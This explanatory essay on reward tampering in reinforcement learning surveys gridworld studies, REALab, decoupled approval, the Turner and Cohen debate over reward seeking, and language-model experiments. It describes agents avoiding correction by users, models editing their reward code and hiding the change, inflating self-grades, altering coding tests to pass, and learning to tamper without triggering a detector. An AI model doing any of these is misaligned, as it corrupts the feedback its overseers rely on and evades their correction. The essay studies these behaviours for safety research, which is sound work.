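Unlike a TI-ignoring agent, an agent of either design has a reason to keep its channel to the user open. It also has a reason to extract information, and nothing in the objective limits how it does so unless it has already learned the user's preferences about privacy or pressure. It could, for example, question a reluctant user far longer than the user would like.

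### Five agents in the grid

The 2021 grid has tiles where the agent can tamper with its reward function and a tile where the user can correct it. The five designs behave as follows.

| Agent | Behaviour in the grid |
|---|---|
| Standard | Gets both settings to +1 and fills the goal area with rocks and diamonds |
| TI-considering | Keeps its present settings, avoiding the user as well as the tampering tiles |
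| TI-ignoring | Takes the best route for its present settings, whether or not they change on the way |
| Direct learning | Visits the user to find out what to collect, then collects it |
| Counterfactual | Visits the user to learn what settings the safe policy would have led to, then acts on them |

The TI-ignoring agent gets its reward function corrected because of where the objects are. The user's tile is directly below the agent's starting square, and the diamond is immediately to the right of that tile. The agent has to stand on the user's tile to push the diamond right, towards the goal area, and when it does, the user corrects its reward function. If the user had been in a distant corner, the agent might never have received the correction. It would have stepped on a tampering tile just as readily if one had been in place of the user's tile.

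The 2019 text shows the TI-considering agent's resistance in a version where an expert and a fool both chase the agent to give it feedback. At first it runs from both. If the expert catches it first and changes its settings, it then runs only from the fool. If the fool catches it first, it runs only from the expert.

### The expert and the fool in numbers

An appendix to the 2019 text works through a smaller example. The user wants diamonds, and an expert has already told the agent so. The agent has two actions left. It can always collect a rock, but an attempt to collect a diamond succeeds only a quarter of the time. It can also ask a fool, who always says "rock". A standard agent gets a reward of 1 whenever what it collects matches the latest feedback.

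Trying for a diamond twice has an expected value of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Every agent in the example assigns it this value, since the expert's answer remains the latest feedback. The agents assign different values to asking the fool and then collecting a rock.

| Agent | Try for diamonds twice | Ask the fool, then collect a rock |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.5 | 1 |
| TI-ignoring | 0.5 | 0 |
| Direct learning | 0.5 | 0 |
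| Counterfactual | 0.5 | 0 |

The standard agent prefers to visit the fool because the fool's answer makes the rock count as a success. The TI-ignoring agent judges the rock by its current feedback, which is "diamond". The direct learner gives the plan 0 only if its likelihood correctly treats the fool as uninformative, and the counterfactual agent does so only if its safe policy never visits the fool.

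The standard agent gains more from changing its reward function when the episode is longer. With n actions, it can use one on the fool and earn n − 1 from rocks, while trying for diamonds throughout is worth n/4. With ten actions, the totals are 9 and 2.5.

### Easy and hard wireheading

Wireheading is an older name for an agent taking control of its own reward. In an August 2019 online discussion of the work, one reader objected that current-RF optimization solves only what Abram Demski had called the "easy problem" of wireheading. In *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), Demski describes "observation-utility" agents, which judge plans with their current utility function instead of predicting what that function will later output, so they have no reason to manipulate the output. The hard problem arises when the function has to measure something an agent can usually manipulate, such as how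 much a human likes a plan.

Everitt agreed that current-RF optimization corresponds to Demski's observation-utility agent, and that reward function tampering, as the 2019 text defined it, corresponds to the easy problem. He said the hard problem corresponds to feedback tampering, which the paper also covers. He added that most of the solutions had already appeared in earlier work, spread across several formalisms, and that he wanted to show RL researchers which solution applied to which problem.

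The objection is right about current-RF optimization but not about the whole paper, since direct learning and the counterfactual design do address manipulated feedback. Designers must still supply the likelihood or the counterfactual model, and much of the hard problem remains there. The TI-ignoring agent has no reason to influence future feedback, but its current reward function may already be wrong. Demski describes a system that learns what counts as building a bridge from labelled examples. The hypothesis "situations that humans labelled as bridge-building" fits those labels at least as well as the intended meaning, and more labelled examples of the same kind cannot rule it out.

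Another reader objected that the model neatly separates actions that affect the agent's goals from actions that affect the rest of the world. Everitt replied that the labels only help people analyse the agent, which needs only query access. But in the 2019 model, giving an agent query access means telling it which part of the state is the reward function. This separation is easy to make in a grid with marked tiles, but harder when the reward function is one of many programs on a computer the agent uses.

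Armstrong compared the paper with his own formalism, in which a learning process assigns probabilities to reward functions for each possible history of actions and observations. He found that the two largely translate into each other. The rule that infers a reward function from feedback corresponds to his learning process, and the user's true preferences are a part of the environment that the agent doesn't observe. When learning is uninfluenceable, the two causal graphs are even more similar, but they divide the information differently. Armstrong's environment contains more than the environment in the tampering model, and a separate rule derives the correct reward function from it. Designers who use his version must specify that rule, while those who use direct learning must specify how the user's preferences produce feedback.

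## 2020 to 2026: false inputs to the reward function, and tests on trained systems

Even a reward function that exactly matches the intended one can give the wrong reward if the agent controls the function's inputs. Everitt and colleagues call this RF-input tampering, the second of the two problems in the 2021 paper. For example, a self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to be at its destination, and then stop driving. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau studied an extreme case, the "delusion box", which lets an agent change its inputs however it chooses.

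### Fake diamonds on the camera

In this part of the 2021 paper, neither the agent nor the reward function has full access to the state of the world. Both receive an observation

Oₜ = O(Sₜ; Θᴼₜ),

where Θᴼₜ describes how the observation relates to the features of the world that matter for the task. Designers expect this relationship to vary somewhat, for example when a robot turns its head. The agent tampers if it pushes the relationship outside the range they intended. The definition refers to task features because a camera with a photograph in front of it still works normally. It shows whatever is in front of the lens, but it no longer shows where the diamonds are.

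In the new grid, the agent sees only four tiles, to its upper right. The reward function counts the diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. Stepping on one tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, and stepping on another adds a fake rock. The fakes act like small pictures taped to the camera lens, so they move with the agent. If the agent tries to add a fifth fake, they all disappear. The agent earns the most reward by filling its view with four fake diamonds and walking to the goal area, although the grid contains only one real diamond.

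The agent can gain reward through the path A₁ → Θᴼ₂ → O₂ → R₂. Current-RF optimization does not block this path, because the current reward function would count the fake diamonds too. Everitt and colleagues describe RF-input tampering as a type of gaming, so tampering and gaming overlap here.

An agent that shares a camera with its reward function has some reason to leave the camera alone, since it needs the view to choose its later moves. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can cover that one without losing any information.

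### Rewards based on history or beliefs

One remedy is to give the reward function every past action and observation, so that it can check exactly which actions the agent took. In the grid, it could reward the agent only for taking one step up, then moving right and stopping. If some deterministic policy reliably does the task, a history-based reward function that avoids the problem must exist. But a designer who can write a function that rewards only one policy could usually program that policy directly. Everitt and colleagues want a function that identifies a completed task and leaves the agent to find an efficient way to do it. Such a function is much harder to write when the agent can influence the observations. This remedy also does not stop reward function tampering, because the original function cannot penalize the agent after being replaced.

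In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed a different remedy, a reward function that scores the agent's belief state instead of the raw observation. A planning agent often condenses its history into a belief state, such as a set of probabilities for where each object is. In the grid, the agent starts with a clear view and can restore it later, so keeping track of the real diamonds helps its model predict future observations. A suitable reward function could then ignore the fakes.

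However, retraining a predictive model can change the format of its beliefs. Suppose the model records 90% confidence that the world is in state 1 as (0.9, 0.1), but after retraining records the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). An unchanged reward function would then encourage the opposite behaviour, so a TI-considering agent may want to preserve its predictive model. A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to influence the model if the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

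Even then, the remedy works only if the reward function can read the agent's beliefs accurately. If it misreads some of them, the agent can earn reward by entering those belief states. Everitt and colleagues consider the beliefs readable in principle, because the relationship between the world and the agent's beliefs stays stable if the agent does not tamper with its model. In practice, the belief state may be the internal state of a neural network, which is hard to interpret. The belief state also cannot contain information that the observations never supplied. A reward function can partly make up for this missing information by rewarding the agent only when evidence of success is clear, which gives the agent a reason to produce that evidence.

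Apart from history-based rewards, all the paper's remedies keep sensitive variables off the path to reward in one or both of two ways:

- **Use the current version of a variable to judge the future.** Current-RF optimization does this with the reward function, and belief-based rewards do it with the predictive model. The cost is time-inconsistency.
- **Use a hidden variable that the agent cannot influence.** Direct learning and the counterfactual design do this with the reward function. Hidden variables are harder to specify and take more computation.

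Designers can also combine remedies by giving a TI-ignoring current-RF agent belief-based rewards. If the paper's assumptions hold, this agent has no instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function or the function's input. Everitt and colleagues named practical algorithms and experiments as the important next step.

### REALab

Krakovna, Everitt and four colleagues had already begun such experiments in 2020 with *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020). Simulated environments normally send rewards to the agent through a channel it cannot interfere with. *REALab* removed that channel. In its 3D environment, the distance between two blocks represents the feedback, and the agent can push, carry or throw the blocks.

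At each step, the feedback program positions one block relative to the other's original location. If the agent moves the block that the program repositions, the error lasts one step, but if the agent moves the other block, every later reading is wrong.

In the main task, small apples in a large room are worth 1 each. A large apple worth 10 lies behind a door, which the agent can unlock by standing on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the agent should collect the small ones first.

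The researchers tried three kinds of feedback. An agent that received ordinary rewards went straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples. An agent that imitated a demonstrator gathered apples and left the blocks alone. A third agent received advice on the long-term value of each action and maximized that value one step at a time. It gathered apples until it came close to a block, then picked up the block.

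REALab measures the difference between the feedback the program wrote and the feedback the agent read. Kumar and colleagues concede that they have no principled way to distinguish active tampering from a failure to keep the equipment working. An agent may bump into a block by accident while exploring. They recommend comparing each design with a baseline agent on both corruption and task success.

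### Decoupled approval

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, used REALab to test a remedy called decoupled approval. A supervisor scores how desirable an action is, including its long-term consequences, and the agent maximizes only the next score. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It performs one, asks the supervisor to score the other, and learns only from that score.

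An example with invented numbers shows why this helps. The supervisor gives 1 to gathering an apple and 0 to moving a block, but moving a block adds 10 to whatever score the agent reads. If the agent asks about the action it performs, it reads 1 for gathering and 10 for moving the block, so it learns to tamper. If it instead chooses the action it performs and the action it asks about separately, with both options equally likely each time, it moves a block half the time regardless of its question. This raises the average score by 5 for both questions. The agent then reads an average of 6 for gathering and 5 for moving the block, which keeps the true difference of 1.

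The general proof has the same structure. Let k be the action in the question, s the current state and s′ the next one. The agent reads

δ(s, k) + c(s′),

where δ is the supervisor's true score and c(s′) is the corruption. In a policy-gradient method, which directly adjusts the probability of each action, the corruption changes the average update by

E[c(s′)] × E[∇ log π(k | s)].

The two expectations separate because the agent chose k independently of the action it performed. The second is always zero because the agent's action probabilities sum to one, so on average the agent learns as if there were no corruption.

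Uesato and colleagues trained each agent twice and tested it over 5,000 episodes. They counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard RL with a tampering penalty | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
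| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on rewards it could not influence | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row is the baseline, so 6% is roughly the rate at which an agent disturbs the blocks without gaining from it. Most of the improvement over standard RL came from switching to approval agents, which look only one step ahead and so do not seek out the blocks. Decoupling then reduced tampering further with both learning methods.

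The tampering penalty failed for a different reason. It relied on a trained detector that fired in 98% of a separate standard agent's episodes. But the agent trained against the detector eventually learned to tamper without triggering it, and did so in 46% of episodes.

The guarantee for decoupled approval assumes that corruption adds the same amount to the score whatever the agent asks about. Uesato and colleagues think this is too strong for many real settings. The assumption fails if, for example, an assistant persuades its user to approve of the kind of persuasion it is using, which they call "self-aggrandizing" behaviour. They suspect the method can still work if the agent is unlikely to try such actions at any given step, and they suggest this may explain its success in REALab, where the assumption may not hold exactly.

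The guarantee also requires the supervisor's approval to be accurate. In the experiments, a neural network trained with access to the true rewards stood in for the supervisor. A human supervisor would have to judge actions the agent never took, and training ran for about 100 million steps, far more than people could score by hand.

### Whether training produces reward seekers

One of the decoupled agents showed a limit of incentive analysis with causal influence diagrams, which starts from an assumption about what the agent optimizes. The Q-learning version includes a correction for how often the agent asks about each action. Without this correction, the algorithm can settle on tampering even though the feedback is the same, and in the main task the tampering rate rose from 12% to 19%. Uesato and colleagues concluded that feedback alone does not determine what a learning algorithm optimizes,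 if it optimizes anything at all.

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target*, against the usual view, that RL does not generally produce reward optimizers. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. This strengthens the robot's tendencies to recognize, pick up and put away trash. If the robot later works out what the button does, its training has given it no reason to press it. It may even have a reason not to, since pressing the button could train it to care about the button instead of the trash.

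Turner anticipates the objection that training selects agents for high reward. He replies that it selects equally for everything that accompanies reward. If the robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet most people do not make that their aim. He also thinks mathematical guarantees that RL finds the reward-maximizing policy don't settle the matter, because they require far more exploration than a real agent could survive.

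He accepts some exceptions. If an agent already acts on thoughts about reward, training can strengthen those thoughts. If an agent hits the button while exploring, it will become more likely to hit it again, so he advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can understand the consequences. The standard agent in REALab fits the second exception, because it could reach the blocks throughout training and received higher observed feedback for moving them. Its 78% tampering rate shows that RL can teach tampering when tampering is available and increases observed feedback, but not that the agent would seek reward in some new way.

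*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) reaches a more worrying conclusion about an idealized agent that learns its goal from observations. Cohen explains the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, with the example of a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward.

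The agent can explain its past rewards as rewards for improving the world or as rewards for whatever number the camera reads. Both explanations fit all the data as long as nobody interferes with the equipment. The agent could test which is right by holding a card that says "1" in front of the camera, and the experiment would be worthwhile. No observation can refute the second explanation, so the agent has a reason to intervene. This is the fake-diamond problem, except that here the agent also has to learn what its reward depends on.

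Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming" because it suggests that designers could avoid the problem by describing the goal better. The box already measures the right thing, but the physical equipment that delivers the measurement is the weak point. The argument depends on several assumptions, including that the agent forms hypotheses at least as well as a human and that its available actions would let it take over. One remedy he discusses is to have the agent maximize only near-term rewards, as the approval agents do.

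He responds to the evolution comparison by arguing that evolution is slow and learns only from lives people actually lead. It has had little time to adapt humans to sperm banks, for instance. An RL algorithm with a learned model of the world can test policies in imagined situations and discard those that would miss out on reward. He therefore expects better algorithms to produce agents that come closer to maximizing reward.

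The two sides disagree more about trained agents than about idealized ones. Turner accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to maximize reward, would seize control of its reward, but he doubts that real training approaches that limit. In 2023 he added a note saying that his essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, which learn without a separate model of the world. Cohen's reply to the evolution comparison relies on such a model. The post *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern disagrees more broadly and holds that many RL algorithms do make reward the target.

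Turner's objection does not refute the 2021 paper, because Everitt and colleagues define an RL agent as any agent that optimizes a reward signal. Their claims therefore start from the premise he disputes. They also state that they focus "solely on outer alignment", meaning the objective that training sets, and not on inner alignment, which concerns whether the trained system adopts that objective. If Turner is right, fewer systems will have the incentives in the paper's diagrams, but more may resemble the CoinRun agents, and such a diagram would not show the goal those agents learned.

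### Evidence from language models

Language models complicate the dispute because they learn from large amounts of text before RL, so they can already have a concept of reward when RL starts to strengthen some of their tendencies. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed this case.

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) tested whether a model that had learned mild forms of gaming would go on to tamper with its reward. Researchers trained the model in a series of environments where cheating earned reward. It started by agreeing with users' political views and later altered a checklist to hide unfinished work. The researchers then gave it access to a copy of its own training code, including the reward function, a situation it had not been trained in.

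The model changed its reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, and took steps to hide the change in seven of them. A model trained only to be helpful never tried to change its reward function in 100,000 trials. Training the first model not to flatter users substantially reduced tampering but did not eliminate it. Standard harmlessness training made no significant difference.

This was reward function tampering in the 2021 paper's sense, and it shows that the behaviour can arise without direct reinforcement. But the model almost never tampered when it had the chance, which is evidence against a reliable preference for reward. The researchers had also told it that it was in training and given it a private space for planning. Anthropic drew no conclusions about how the production models of 2024 would behave in realistic settings, and those models are now several generations old.

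In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) varied whether a model's grade of its own answer determined its reward. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do arithmetic, classify film reviews and summarize news. In one condition, the model received its own grade as its reward. In another, it still graded itself, but its reward came from an external score. The prompts were identical, so any difference in results came from whether the grade set the reward.

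When Llama's grades set its reward for summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while measured quality stayed near 0.05. With external rewards and no self-grading, quality reached about 0.20. Across the experiment, self-grades for summaries exceeded measured quality by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they did not, so the link to reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the gap. Some of the remaining 0.55 may come from the quality measure, which counts word overlap with a reference summary and can give a good summary a low score.

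This experiment measured a very simple form of tampering with the reward's input, since the researchers asked the model for the number that became its reward. Grade inflation fell when they cut the path from grade to reward, which agrees with the path rule. The result does not settle the dispute over reward seeking, because the policy-gradient training would strengthen a habit of giving high grades whether or not the model had any concept of reward. Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades even without the direct link, to influence decisions about its deployment. In a diagram, that would be a second path, from the grade through the developers' decisions to something the model values.

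*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes another setting where tampering is possible by design. During RL on coding tasks, the model can alter the tests that score its programs, and it learns to make them pass whether or not the program works. Altering the tests is reward function tampering, whereas writing a program that exploits weak tests would be gaming. The researchers use this setting to study how the behaviour develops inside a model, and they say production coding systems are not normally set up this way. They add that denying a model permission to edit its tests is generally simpler than intervening in its internal representations.

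Everitt and colleagues doubted that this kind of isolation would remain an effective defence as agents become more capable. Their model also assumes that the agent learns while it acts. Kumar and colleagues point out that learning only from data collected beforehand can remove most opportunities to tamper. But they expect realistic systems to alternate between collecting data, learning and acting, and each new round gives the system another chance to influence the feedback it will learn from.
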